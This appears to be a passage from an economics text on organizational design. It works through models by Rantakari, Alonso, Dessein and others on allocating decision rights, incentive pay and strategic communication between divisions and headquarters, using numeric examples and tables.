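The two-division model gives both divisions the same stake in coordination, but often one division needs it much more than the other. Suppose one division supplies an input to the other and can also sell it on the open market. The buyer then loses more than the supplier when their production plans do not match. Rantakari uses this example to motivate the general version of his model, in which the divisions can differ and the firm can divide authority unevenly.

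### Four ways to assign two decisions

In Rantakari's notation, division i loses

kᵢ[(1 − rᵢ)(dᵢ − θᵢ)² + rᵢ(d1 − d2)²]

The *dependency* r, between 0 and 1, is the share of weight on coordination rather than adaptation. The *size* k measures how much the division's decisions matter overall. The divisions may also differ in volatility, the variance of their local conditions. The equal divisions of the earlier sections have r = δ/(1 + δ) and k = 1 + δ. Managers again care only about their own divisions (λ = 1) unless stated otherwise.

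Besides centralization and decentralization, Rantakari studies two asymmetric structures. Under *partial centralization*, headquarters controls one division's design and the other division's manager controls that of their own division. Under *directional authority*, one manager controls both designs.

Suppose the American and Japanese divisions have the same size (k = 1) and the same volatility σ², but r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0.95. Japanese customers buy mostly on price, say, so the Japanese division gains a lot from sharing parts with the American product and little from a design of its own. Someone who knew both tastes and cared about joint profit would choose

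d1 = 0.91θ1 + 0.09θ2

d2 = 0.88θ1 + 0.12θ2

Both markets would get something close to the ideal American design, and the expected loss would be 0.088σ².

**Decentralization.** Each manager puts a weight of 1 − r on his own market's taste and r on the design he expects from the other. If both knew everything, they would choose d1 = 0.95θ1 + 0.05θ2 and d2 = 0.90θ1 + 0.10θ2. The designs favor the American division slightly too much, because the manager who needs coordination less can wait for the other to come to him. This also determines what they tell each other. Manager i would like manager j to believe (1 + b)θᵢ, where

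b = (1 − rⱼ) / [rⱼ(1 − rᵢ)]

The American manager's b is only 0.11, because his Japanese colleague adapts almost fully to his design. The Japanese manager's b is 20. The residual variance share S is therefore 0.03 for American tastes and 0.24 for Japanese tastes. The main weakness is that even this small uncertainty about American tastes causes large losses, because the Japanese manager tries to match a design he cannot predict exactly.

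The American manager would also rather not listen, because listening would lead him to give way. His division would lose 0.0023σ² because of Japanese tastes if he knew them exactly, but only 0.0013σ² if he committed to ignoring them. By Rantakari's condition, a manager with r1 = 0.5 prefers not to listen once his colleague's dependency exceeds 0.59.

Under centralization, headquarters applies the full-information rule to its estimates, so its decisions favor nobody. The reports it receives are somewhat better than the messages between managers, with S at 0.028 for American tastes and 0.20 for Japanese tastes. But headquarters has no knowledge of its own, so whatever it fails to learn about American tastes makes the American design less suited to them.

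Suppose authority is partially centralized, with headquarters taking over only the Japanese design. Headquarters also counts the American division's coordination losses, so it follows the American design even more closely than the Japanese manager would. The American manager, who still sets his own design, gets even more of what he wants and has less reason to exaggerate, and his S falls to 0.021. The drawback is that Japanese tastes have even less influence.

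If headquarters took over the American design instead, it would have to rely on reports about the tastes that matter most. It would also accommodate the Japanese design more than the American manager would, so he would exaggerate more and his S would rise to 0.040.

Under directional authority, one manager controls both designs. If the American manager has control, he sets both equal to θ1, and his division loses nothing. He has no use for messages from the Japanese manager, so strategic communication causes no loss, but he ignores Japanese tastes completely. If the Japanese manager had control, the designs would ignore American tastes instead, and the loss would be ten times as large.

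The table shows the expected losses in units of σ², with rounded entries. The unavoidable loss in every row is 0.0881.

| Structure | Biased decisions | Poor information | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American manager controls both | 0.0119 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| Headquarters controls the Japanese design only | 0.0034 | 0.0100 | 0.1016 |
| Headquarters controls both | 0 | 0.0140 | 0.1022 |
| Each manager controls his own | 0.0026 | 0.0144 | 0.1051 |
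| Headquarters controls the American design only | 0.0023 | 0.0189 | 0.1093 |
| Japanese manager controls both | 0.9119 | 0 | 1.0000 |

The American manager makes the most biased decisions of the top four but still gets the best result, because ignoring Japanese tastes does less harm than any attempt to exchange information. These four differ by only about 5 percent from best to worst, and the arrangement in the last row is the one to avoid.

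### When one division cares little about adaptation

Directional authority wins here only because Japanese tastes hardly matter. Holding both sizes at 1 and r1 at 0.5, the expected losses change as follows with the Japanese division's dependency:

| r2 | Headquarters controls both | Headquarters controls the Japanese design only | Each manager controls his own | American manager controls both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
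| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.296 | 0.315 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.100 |

Headquarters should keep both decisions until r2 reaches about 0.94, where centralization, partial centralization and directional authority are almost tied. Above that value, the American manager should make both decisions.

Partial centralization can also be the best of the four. If r1 is 0.7 and r2 is 0.95, the loss is 0.0962 when headquarters controls only the Japanese design, 0.0965 when it controls both, 0.0990 under decentralization and 0.1000 when the American manager controls both. The American division now gains more from coordination too, so its manager adapts more to the Japanese design. Matching local tastes exactly is not very important for either division, and headquarters can get most of the benefit of directional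 authority by moving the Japanese design towards the American one without ignoring Japanese tastes.

A manager who controls both designs will always make them match, however much or little he values coordination, because a mismatch would hurt his own division and bring it no benefit. The firm loses only the other division's adaptation. If manager 1 takes both decisions, the expected loss is k2(1 − r2) times the sum of the two variances. The firm should therefore give both designs to the manager whose division values adaptation more. For divisions of equal size, that is the division with the lower dependency, which needs coordination less.

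### When both divisions value adaptation equally

A division can also be more dependent without putting less weight on adapting to its own market. Suppose both divisions put a weight of 1 on adaptation, but the American division puts a weight of 0.11 on coordination and the Japanese division puts a weight of 1 on it. In Rantakari's terms, r1 = 0.1 and r2 = 0.5, and the Japanese division is larger overall because it puts more weight on coordination.

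The best designs would now compromise evenly, with d1 = 0.66θ1 + 0.34θ2 and d2 = 0.34θ1 + 0.66θ2. Fully informed managers left to themselves would choose d1 = 0.95θ1 + 0.05θ2 and d2 = 0.47θ1 + 0.53θ2. The American manager barely compromises, while the Japanese manager gives nearly half the weight to the American market. The total expected loss under decentralization is 1.030σ², of which 0.263σ² comes from biased decisions and 0.077σ² from poor information.

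Headquarters can correct most of this by taking over only the American design. With full information, that structure would produce d1 = 0.64θ1 + 0.36θ2 and d2 = 0.32θ1 + 0.68θ2, which are almost the best designs. The Japanese division bears nine-tenths of the coordination loss, so its manager neglects only one-tenth of it when he considers just his own division. The American manager, who loses his decision right, would neglect nine-tenths. The expected loss falls to 0.790σ².

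Full centralization does slightly worse, with a loss of 0.795σ². It removes a small remaining bias, but it gives up the Japanese manager's direct knowledge of his market. If headquarters controlled only the Japanese design, the loss would be 1.033σ², slightly higher than if both managers kept control of their designs.

These cases explain the main regions in Rantakari's map of preferred structures:

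| The divisions | Preferred structure |
|---|---|
| Both have low dependency | Decentralization |
| Both have intermediate or high dependency, not too different | Centralization |
| One is clearly more dependent, and both value adaptation equally | Headquarters controls the less dependent division |
| One is highly dependent and cares little about adaptation | Headquarters controls the more dependent division, or the other manager controls both |

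Centralizing the division that most needs coordination is therefore a good choice only if that division has little use for local knowledge. If it does need to adapt to local conditions, the firm gains more by limiting the discretion of the division that depends less on coordination.

Rantakari sees examples of these uneven structures in the histories of computer firms. In 1980, IBM gave its new personal computer division considerable autonomy, while headquarters kept close control of the mainframe business. He reads this as partial centralization, suited to a small unit that faced a fast-changing market and initially had little effect on the rest of the firm. IBM took back control in 1985, after the two businesses began to interfere with each other. After its contest with Netscape, Microsoft placed its internet division under the operating systems division, which resembles directional authority.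 These interpretations are plausible, but Rantakari made them after the fact and did not measure dependency in either firm.

### Size and volatility

Under decentralization, the divisions' sizes do not affect the decisions, because each manager cares only about his own division. If both divisions have r = 0.5 but the American one is nine times as large, each manager still moves a third of the way towards the other's taste, although nearly all the firm's profit depends on the American design. With the smaller division's size set to 1, the loss is 2.50σ² under decentralization and 0.96σ² under centralization. The loss is lowest, at 0.95σ², when headquarters controls only the small division.

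If the American division is 19 times as large as the other, its manager should control both designs. The loss is then 1.00σ², compared with 1.05σ² under either full or partial centralization and 5.00σ² under decentralization. A large difference in size can therefore justify directional authority even when both divisions depend equally on coordination.

Alonso and colleagues also vary the divisions' size and dependency, but they compare only centralization and decentralization. They find that, for any own-division bias, centralization performs better if coordination is important enough. When dependency is unequal, it is enough that one division has a strong need for coordination. Decentralization still performs better when the bias is small enough, provided the divisions' sizes don't differ too much.

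Volatility works in a similar way. Rantakari finds that a division whose market is relatively more volatile should get more authority. In the original example, with r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0.95, each unit of variance adds the following amounts to the loss:

| Structure | American variance | Japanese variance |
|---|---|---|
| American manager controls both | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Headquarters controls the Japanese design only | 0.0551 | 0.0465 |
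| Headquarters controls both | 0.0569 | 0.0452 |
| Each manager controls his own | 0.0590 | 0.0462 |

Giving the American manager control of both designs is most valuable when most of the variation is in American tastes. Once the variance of Japanese tastes reaches about one and a half times that of American tastes, headquarters should make both decisions.

### Managers who care somewhat about each other

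If the managers put some weight on each other's profits, their decisions improve faster than their messages. Rantakari finds that every other structure therefore gains relative to full centralization, which depends most on accurate messages. Decentralization and directional authority gain the most, because their decisions were the most biased to begin with.

When the divisions are equal, headquarters loses its role at the 17/28 threshold, before the managers' interests are fully aligned. Rantakari finds no such threshold when the divisions are unequal. However small the remaining bias, there are some combinations of divisions for which it is still best for headquarters to make at least one decision. This is consistent with the finding of Alonso and colleagues that decentralization beats centralization when the bias is small enough, because they reduce the bias for a fixed pair of divisions,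 while Rantakari fixes the bias and considers all pairs, including very uneven ones. He also allows partial centralization.

In the second chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Essays in organizational economics*, Rantakari (2007) models a firm whose managers gather information and that can use pay to influence them. He finds that the firm should centralize only when coordination matters enough and when aligning the managers' interests would do too much harm to the quality of the information they gather.

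### A leader and a follower

A firm can also create an asymmetry between equal divisions by letting one manager decide first. In the sequential version of Alonso and colleagues' model, the follower sends a message, the leader chooses his design, and the follower sees that design before choosing his own. The follower no longer has to guess what the leader will do, so one might expect better coordination.

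Take two equal divisions with λ = δ = 1, and let the American manager lead. The Japanese manager will choose d2 = (θ2 + d1)/2, halfway between his market's taste and the design he sees. The American manager knows this, so he can calculate his own loss as

(d1 − θ1)² + (d1 − θ2)²/4

which is smallest in expectation at d1 = 0.8θ1 + 0.2m2, where m2 is his estimate of Japanese tastes. If both managers decided at the same time, the weight on his own market would be 0.67. He can afford to stay closer to American tastes because the Japanese manager has to adjust to whatever he does.

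The Japanese manager can now move the American design by only 0.2 for each unit of taste he claims, compared with 0.33 before. To bring it to his own market's taste, he would have to convince the American manager that Japanese tastes were five times as far from average as they really are. His b rises from 2 to 4, and S for his message rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The leader therefore adapts more and hears less. At δ = 1, the expected losses per unit of total variance are:

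| λ | Centralization | Managers decide at the same time | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.412 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 0.6 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 0.544 |

At λ = 0.6, the managers do slightly better than headquarters if they decide at the same time and slightly worse if they decide in sequence. For selfish managers, the gap between the two timings becomes large as δ grows. If they decide in sequence, the follower then copies the leader, so the leader chooses what suits his own market and the loss approaches 1. The loss approaches 0.57 both under centralization and when the managers decide at the same time. Alonso and colleagues find that with sequential decisions and equally volatile markets, centralization does better for every λ above 1/2 once δ is large enough. For any given δ, the managers still do better if their bias is small enough.

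When decisions are sequential, the follower learns everything he needs to know about the leader's plans from the leader's design. This informational advantage is worth more when the leader's market is more volatile than the follower's. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, the leader-follower arrangement beats both alternatives if the leader's market accounts for more than about 62 percent of the total variance.

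A firm might go further and let the better informed manager make both decisions. In an abstract, Alonso and colleagues say that this is optimal when his division has more private information, the bias is small and the need for coordination is large. In the published article, they add that it is even better to let him decide first and leave the other manager his own decision. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, a manager who makes both decisions does better than headquarters only if his market accounts for at least 80 percent of the variance. If he just decides first, a share of about 55 percent is enough, because the other manager can still use what he knows about his own market.

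### Sharing control with one informed agent

Dividing authority can also improve communication when only one person is informed. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) studies an uninformed principal and an informed agent who must set interdependent activities. The agent may want higher or lower levels of each activity than would maximize profit. The principal can commit only to who decides what, and Alonso assumes that the agent reports strategically whenever the principal keeps any decision. According to Rantakari's summary, sharing control makes the agent's reports more informative when the decisions are complementary.

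For example, suppose θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the principal loses (a1 − θ)² + (a2 − θ)² + (a1 − a2)² when the activities are set at a1 and a2. The agent knows θ and would like both activities to be higher by β. If the principal controls both, she faces Crawford and Sobel's problem with a bias of β. If the agent controls both, he sets each at θ + β, and she loses 2β².

Now let the agent control a1 and the principal a2. She expects him to set a1 too high, and because the two should match, she sets a2 above her own estimate of θ by β/3. The agent already gets a third of the increase he wants without having to exaggerate, so the bias in his reports is only 2β/3. The principal's expected losses are:

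| β | Principal controls both | Control is shared | Agent controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.122 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| 0.35 | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.245 |

When the agent's bias β is 0.25, he cannot credibly tell the principal anything if he controls neither activity, but controlling one lets him credibly report whether θ is above or below 1/6. Sharing control is best at this intermediate bias. At 0.20, it is better to let him control both activities, and at 0.35, the harm from letting him control one outweighs the benefit of his better reports.

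## Synergies, effort and local initiative

Every comparison so far has taken the managers' own-division bias λ as fixed, but the bias comes partly from how the firm pays them. The pay that makes a manager work hard for his division also gives him a reason to distort his reports and decisions. *Organizing for Synergies* (Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, 2010) studies both effects in one model, where the bias results from the pay the firm chooses.

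### One manager for both factories

In the model, a company makes and sells a product in each of two markets. Each market needs its own marketing manager, because selling there takes specialized knowledge. The company can run the two factories separately or put both under a *functional manager*, who is responsible for one activity across the whole company. Only a functional manager can find the savings from standardizing the two products. Large companies often centralize some activities this way. Procter & Gamble centralizes product development and finance but leaves sales and manufacturing to regional units, while General Electric centralizes sourcing.

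In the two-division model, headquarters cares about joint profit by assumption, but the firm has to give a functional manager an incentive to run his department well.

Suppose standardizing would save the factories an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. Each market independently has a 50 percent chance of needing a tailored product. If it does, standardizing costs that division 5 in revenue, and otherwise it costs nothing. The managers learn these amounts only after the firm has settled pay and authority. Suppose also, for now, that every manager observes all the amounts. The firm cannot write standardization into a contract, because a judge could see that two products differ but not whether the differences matter to customers.

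Someone who cared about total profit would standardize whenever the saving exceeded the revenue loss, which is 0, 5 or 10. That policy is worth 2.56 on average. Standardizing every time is worth only 1, because the average saving is 6 and the average loss is 5.

### Pay that produces both effort and bias

The functional manager receives a share c of any reduction in manufacturing costs. Effort e lowers a factory's costs by ve and costs him e²/2, so he chooses e = cv. A larger share makes him work harder, but it also exposes him to random swings in costs, and the firm must compensate him for that risk. Let n be the variance of these swings, with his risk aversion set to 1. If effort were the only concern, the best share would be

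c = v² / (v² + n)

A manager on this contract would standardize every time, because savings raise his pay and lost revenue does not reduce it. The firm can restrain him by also giving him a share g of both divisions' revenues. He then standardizes only if

saving > (g/c) × revenue loss

At g = c his decisions would be ideal. But revenues also fluctuate, so a revenue share adds risk without making him work harder. The firm therefore reduces his cost share as well. If revenues are as noisy as costs and a stands for the ratio g/c, the best cost share is

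c = v² / [v² + n(1 + a²)]

Dessein and colleagues show that the best ratio always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Near 1, a slight decrease changes only decisions where the saving and the loss almost balance, so it does little harm but noticeably reduces risk. Near 0, a slight increase adds almost no risk and prevents the worst mistakes, in which the firm gives up revenue for a tiny saving. The functional manager is therefore always somewhat biased and standardizes too often.

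In terms of the own-division bias, a ratio of a corresponds to λ = 1/(1 + a). With n = 16, the best contracts are:

| Value of effort, v | Cost share if only effort mattered | Cost share, c | Revenue share, g | Corresponding λ | Gain from standardizing | Cost of lower effort and added risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.53 | 0.30 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 0.34 | 1.45 |
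| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 1.21 |

When effort matters little, the firm can keep pay nearly balanced and get nearly ideal decisions. When effort matters more, the firm accepts worse decisions. At v = 4, when both markets need tailored products, the functional manager standardizes once the saving reaches 3, although he should do so only once it reaches 10.

At v = 8, the manager bears slightly more risk and works slightly less hard than he would if only effort mattered. Dessein and colleagues conclude that the amount of incentive pay is a poor guide to how strongly it motivates a manager.

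### Giving the marketing managers a veto

The firm can instead let the functional manager propose standardization and let either marketing manager refuse. This is more practical in purchasing, where divisions can keep enough staff to ignore a central proposal, than in a shared factory. A marketing manager whose pay depends only on his division's revenue refuses if his market needs a tailored product, and otherwise has no reason to object. The firm then standardizes only when neither division would lose revenue. This happens a quarter of the time and saves 6 on average, so the expected gain is 1.5.

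That gain requires no change in anyone's pay, so the firm loses no effort. In the example, functional control is better at v = 2, with a net gain of 2.23, but the veto is better once v exceeds about 3.75.

Under the veto, the firm loses every opportunity in which one division would lose 5 and the factories would save more than 5. In the example, those opportunities are worth 1.02 on average. The firm could try to recover some of them by giving the marketing managers a share of the cost savings, but Dessein and colleagues show that functional control would then be better, as long as cost figures are at least about as noisy as revenue figures. A marketing manager considers only his own division's loss, so he typically demands the same saving whether or not the other division loses too.

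A veto wastes less when the two markets tend to need tailored products at the same time. If they always did, a veto would be worth 3.00 out of a possible 3.08, because one division would never block a change that suited the other.

Functional control is better when the savings are large. If they ranged up to 24 instead of 12, a functional manager with no revenue share would standardize every time and gain 7.0 out of a possible 7.8. The veto would gain only 3.0. Dessein and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why mergers deliver their expected cost savings more often than their expected revenue gains. They cite McKinsey figures showing that 35 percent of mergers miss their cost target and 70 percent miss their revenue target. Cost savings often depend on a few large consolidations, while extra revenue may require many judgments about which joint offers are worthwhile.

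Dessein and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of authority with Jacobs Suchard, a European coffee and confectionery company. In the late 1980s, the company planned to replace nineteen plants with six main ones and to take manufacturing away from the general managers of its business units. The manufacturing unit's decisions appear to have caused considerable conflict with those units. For marketing, the company appointed sponsors for its five main confectionery brands. The sponsors could only suggest common packaging and products, and the general managers seem to have ignored many of their suggestions. Dessein and colleagues do not claim to know whether either change was a mistake.

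### Paying for honest reports

Now suppose that only the marketing managers know what standardizing would cost their divisions. If the cost is sometimes zero, as in the example, a manager who faces no cost can safely admit it. But if the cost is either 1 or 5, with equal probability, a manager whose cost is 1 may claim that it is 5 to make the functional manager require a larger saving before standardizing.

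If the other division's cost is 1, the lie raises the required saving from 2a to 6a. If it is 5, the lie raises it from 6a to 10a. Over both cases, the savings that the lie blocks average 6a, half of which would have gone to the liar's own division. Let q be his share of his division's cost savings divided by his share of its revenue. He tells the truth if

q × 3a ≥ 1

With a = 0.8, q has to be at least 0.42. With a = 0.3, it has to be at least 1.11, so the marketing manager would need a larger stake in costs than in revenue. The more biased the functional manager is, the larger the stake in costs a marketing manager needs to report honestly. A biased functional manager standardizes even when the saving is small, so a marketing manager who lies blocks only small savings and gives up little.

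Honest reports may not be worth the weaker incentives they require. If savings range up to 12, honest reports raise the expected gain by at most 0.33, and by only 0.17 at a = 0.3. Without them, the functional manager acts on the average cost, so the center is both biased and uninformed, but the marketing managers can keep strong incentives. Dessein and colleagues find that firms should weaken incentives to get honest reports when local costs vary widely, and forgo such reports when effort or the savings from standardizing matter enough.

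### Rare ideas and seniority

Hart and Moore leave out pay and ask who should have authority over whom. In their model, each asset, such as a factory, has a chain of command, and the most senior person with an idea for the asset decides how to use it. Specialists think about one asset, while coordinators think about using several together. A coordinator's idea is worth nothing unless the coordinator controls all the assets it involves.

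Suppose each of two specialists has an idea half the time, worth 10, and a coordinator has one a fifth of the time, worth 25. If the coordinator is senior, the expected value is

0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × (2 × 0.5 × 10) = 13

If she is junior, she can act only when neither specialist has an idea, and the expected value is

2 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × (0.2 × 25) = 11.25

If her idea were worth only 12, she would do slightly more good as a junior (10.6) than as a senior (10.4), but making her a third specialist would be better still, yielding 12.5. Hart and Moore show that this reasoning holds generally when people are equally able at every job and the firm chooses both jobs and ranks. Wherever two people share an asset, the one less likely to have an idea should be senior. Someone who rarely has ideas belongs in the firm only if those ideas are very valuable, and then nobody should be able to block them.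 Hart and Moore think that broad ideas are usually rarer than narrow ones, which would put coordinators at the top.

The value of coordination also determines how centralized the firm should be, measured by the probability that a coordinator makes the decision. With four people and the same probabilities, the firm should split in two if a coordinator's idea is worth less than about 24. Between 24 and 28, it should place two coordinators above two specialists. Above 28, all four should be coordinators.

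The center in this model can be uninformed or biased. In one of Hart and Moore's interpretations, everyone shares a goal, but a general in the heat of battle does not know whether his officers have ideas. In another, everyone knows all the ideas, but each manager benefits only from his own. If the senior person were both informed and impartial, she would defer to whoever had the best idea, and rank would not matter.

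Hart and Moore take the chance of having an idea as given, and contrast this with Aghion and Tirole (1997), who emphasize the incentive to come up with ideas. In the example, a senior coordinator overrules each specialist a fifth of the time, which reduces the specialist's reward for looking for ideas.

### Bosses who overlook private benefits

In *A Theory of Firm Scope*, Hart and Holmström (2010) consider managers and workers who care about more than profit, such as doing their jobs the way they prefer. When two units are independent, each unit's manager takes into account the private benefits of the people in that unit but ignores effects on the other unit. A boss in charge of both units counts the profits of both but gives too little weight to these private benefits.

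Suppose a common standard would add 6 to each division's profit, but reduce the American manager's private benefits by 8 and the Japanese manager's by 1. The net gain is 3, but an independent American division would refuse. A boss who counted only profit would correctly adopt the standard. But if the Japanese manager also lost 8, the net gain would be −4, and the boss would still adopt it. Such a boss is biased even when fully informed. The functional manager, by contrast, was biased because of the pay the firm used to motivate him.

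Biased managers can also resist a center that knows which decision it wants. Dessein's *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries* compares an employee with an independent supplier who owns the machines and bears all the costs. Suppose a manager asks for a change that adds 10 to the firm's profit and 3 to the cost of making a part. The supplier will refuse unless he receives at least 30 percent of the extra profit. An employee who bears only a tenth of the costs will agree for 3 percent. The supplier works harder to keep costs down, but he is more likely to refuse changes the manager wants.

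### Capital for the better project

Friebel and Raith (2010), in *Resource Allocation and Organizational Form*, study a headquarters that moves resources between divisions. The division managers must first work to create good projects and then report the projects' quality honestly. Rantakari (2008), in *Organizational Design and Environmental Volatility*, summarizes an earlier version of their paper as a tension between strong rewards for a manager's own division, which encourage effort, and a stake in the whole firm, which encourages honesty.

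For example, suppose extra capital would earn 4 in the American division and 10 in the Japanese one. The American manager will admit this only if his share of the Japanese division's profit is at least 40 percent of his share of his own division's profit. Headquarters is unbiased but uninformed, as in the two-division model. According to Rantakari, a decentralized firm in the earlier version gives its managers no stake in each other's results, because headquarters is always better placed to reallocate resources.

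### Choosing how closely to integrate

In the two-division model, the need for coordination, δ, was a fixed feature of the business. Rantakari lets the firm choose it, along with pay and decision rights. Sharing factories and distribution reduces costs, but it makes a mismatch between the divisions more harmful.

This gives volatility a role that it did not have when δ was fixed. Suppose managers are selfish and closer integration would save 4 but raise δ from 0.1 to 1. At δ = 0.1, the best structure is decentralization, which loses 0.158 per unit of total variance. At δ = 1, it is centralization, which loses 0.460. If the total variance is 10, integration adds 3.0 to the loss, less than the 4 it saves, so the firm should integrate and centralize. If the variance is 20, integration adds 6.0, so the firm should keep the divisions separate and decentralize.

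The conclusion can reverse if volatile markets are also harder to understand. If the managers learned nothing about local tastes, both designs would stay fixed and the expected loss would be the same at every δ, so the firm might as well take the savings from integration. Rantakari finds that volatility makes decentralization more likely only if it leads the firm to integrate less.

Rantakari's results on pay also differ from those of Dessein and colleagues. In their model, when circumstances change, a functional manager's cost share and the alignment of his incentives move in opposite directions. Rantakari finds that strong incentives and a greater weight on firm-wide results generally go together. His managers put effort into learning about local conditions, whereas the functional manager in the other model puts effort into lowering costs. A likely explanation is that information is worth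 more when the managers who gather it also report it accurately and use it well, so alignment increases the return to effort.

### Competition between firms

In the 2015 model of Alonso and colleagues, tougher competition can favor centralization because it makes the divisions' outputs more interdependent. Each division is a monopolist in its own market, and tougher competition here means only that its customers respond more to price.

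Let b measure that response, and let each extra unit that one division produces change the other's unit cost by h. For each such unit, the other division's output must then change by −bh to maximize joint profit. The interdependence |t| is therefore b|h|, so it doubles when customers become twice as sensitive to price. In the earlier example, deciding at headquarters was better only if |t| exceeded about 0.74. Suppose h is −0.5 because larger volumes make shared parts cheaper. The managers should then decide if b is 1, which makes |t| 0.5, but headquarters should decide if b is 1.6, which makes |t| 0.8.

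Alonso and colleagues point to Unilever, whose division managers had wide authority until 1999. The company then centralized in several steps. Its chief executive, Patrick Cescau, said that highly autonomous operating companies had become less suited to a global, competitive market. This is one company's account of its own decision. Unilever also cited the advantages of global scale, which might have favored centralization even if competition had not changed.

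Competition can also make effort more valuable. Alonso and colleagues describe a 2003 result by Raith that firms should give managers stronger incentives when customers are more sensitive to price, because low costs then matter more. In the model of Dessein and colleagues, a higher value of effort favors a veto for the marketing managers over functional control. Tougher competition may therefore favor central control by making the divisions more interdependent, and local control by making their managers' effort more valuable. The 2015 model of Alonso and colleagues doesn't include effort, and the 2010 model of Dessein and colleagues doesn't include competition, so neither determines which effect is larger.

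## What changes when the organization can commit, pay or verify

In the two-division model, letting managers choose the designs is better when their biases are small, but only because headquarters cannot commit to how it will use their reports. If it could commit, then by the revelation principle it would never do worse than managers who decide for themselves.

### The revelation principle

The proof takes any decentralized arrangement and builds a centralized copy of it.

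1. When managers talk and then decide for themselves, each follows a plan. It covers what he says for every taste he might observe, and which design he chooses given that taste and what he has heard.
2. Headquarters asks both managers for their tastes. It promises to work out what they would have said and chosen under their plans, and to impose those designs.
3. A manager who misreports his taste gets what he would have got in the decentralized firm by acting as if his market were different. He could have done that there, and it did not pay.
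4. Both managers therefore report truthfully, and the designs are the same as before.

Headquarters can copy its own cheap-talk equilibrium in the same way, so it can always match the better of the two structures. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, the loss was 0.420 when the managers decided and 0.421 when headquarters decided without commitment. With commitment, headquarters would have a loss of at most 0.420.

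An organization that can commit can often do better than by delegating the decision. In the example with one informed sender and a bias of 0.05, the receiver's expected squared error was 0.016 when she kept control and 0.0025 when the sender decided. If she can commit, she can promise to take any action he proposes up to 0.95. He still overshoots by 0.05 when the true value is below 0.9, but the cap limits him above that, and the expected squared error falls to 0.0023. Without commitment, her promise isn't credible, because she would subtract 0.05 from whatever he proposed.

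In *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, Mookherjee (2006) writes that the revelation principle assumes that communicating, processing information and writing complicated contracts cost nothing, that the agents do not collude, and that the principal commits to the arrangement and never renegotiates it. He likens the principle to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner's claim, in the 1930s debate over socialism, that a central mechanism could reproduce the incentives of a market. Hayek in effect objected to the first premise. Another survey, *Can the Theory of Incentives Explain Decentralization?*, presents renegotiation, collusion and limits on communication as conditions under which decentralization can be optimal.

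The argument also assumes that headquarters can implement the designs it chooses. In one of Dessein's models of the firm, a manager's orders are themselves cheap talk, so they take effect only if employees are willing to follow them.

### Charging managers for the other division's loss

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile. Suppose δ = 1 and managers care only about their own divisions and their pay. Headquarters asks the managers to report the tastes, then chooses the designs by applying the full-information formula to their reports, r1 and r2. It charges each manager the loss that these designs cause the other division, taking the other manager's report as true. Economists call this a Groves payment.

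Each design differs from its own market's reported taste by 0.4 of the gap between the reports, and the two designs differ by 0.2 of that gap. Each manager therefore pays

(0.4² + 0.2²)(r1 − r2)² = 0.2(r1 − r2)²

Suppose again that American tastes are at 2 and Japanese tastes at zero. If the American manager tells the truth, his division loses 0.80 and he pays 0.80. If he claims 3, his division loses 0.40 but he pays 1.80, which leaves him 0.60 worse off overall. Since he bears both divisions' losses, he wants the same designs as headquarters, and telling the truth is best for him whatever the Japanese manager reports.

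The expected loss falls from 0.460 under centralization with cheap talk to the unavoidable 0.400. Headquarters can add the average charge back to each manager's salary as a fixed sum, which does not affect what he reports. It has to commit only to the payments, because once the reports are honest, it would choose the promised designs anyway.

The managers could also keep their decision rights and pay a similar charge based on the designs they choose. Each would then aim to maximize joint profit, and the loss would again be 0.400. With ideal payments, the firm therefore has no reason to prefer either structure.

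Real payments are less than ideal because the charges can be large. If the reported tastes are 10 apart, each manager pays 20, and some managers could not afford that or would want extra pay for the risk.

Collusion is a more serious problem, because both managers pay less if they report similar tastes. If they know each other's markets and share the proceeds, they do best by reporting a fifth of the true gap. With tastes at 2 and 0, they would report 1.2 and 0.8, and each would pay 0.03 instead of 0.80. Headquarters would then choose nearly identical designs, and the expected loss would rise to 0.464, slightly more than under cheap talk without payments.

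According to Mookherjee, economists who allow secret side contracts reach different conclusions about delegation. Baliga and Sjöström (1998) consider two workers, one of whom sees how hard the other works and can take a bribe to keep quiet. In a wide range of cases, the firm loses nothing by paying only one of them and letting him pay the other. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2004) consider suppliers who privately know their costs, and find that putting one supplier in charge of the other is always worse. If the agents collude in the same way under both structures, delegation can do no better than central contracting, since a principal who may contract with everyone can choose to contract with only one.

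### A limited number of messages

Commitment does not help headquarters learn facts that managers cannot fully communicate. Suppose that payments make both managers honest and loyal to joint profit, but each can send only one of k messages. Dividing the range of tastes into k equal intervals leaves 1/k² of the variance unknown. The formulas for noisy channels then give a loss at δ = 1 of 0.4 + 0.6/k² if headquarters decides and 0.4 + 0.267/k² if the managers decide. With two messages, the losses are 0.55 and 0.47, and with ten they are 0.406 and 0.403. The loss is smaller under the managers for every k, but the difference is very small when k is large.

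Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992) found a similar result for a firm that buys from two producers with private costs. As Mookherjee summarizes it, with any finite number of messages, the firm does strictly better by letting one producer contract with the other than by contracting with both itself. The producer in charge can set quantities using his exact costs, while the firm would know them only approximately. The proof requires costs to have a particular form and contracts to meet three conditions, which address what the firm loses by using a middleman.

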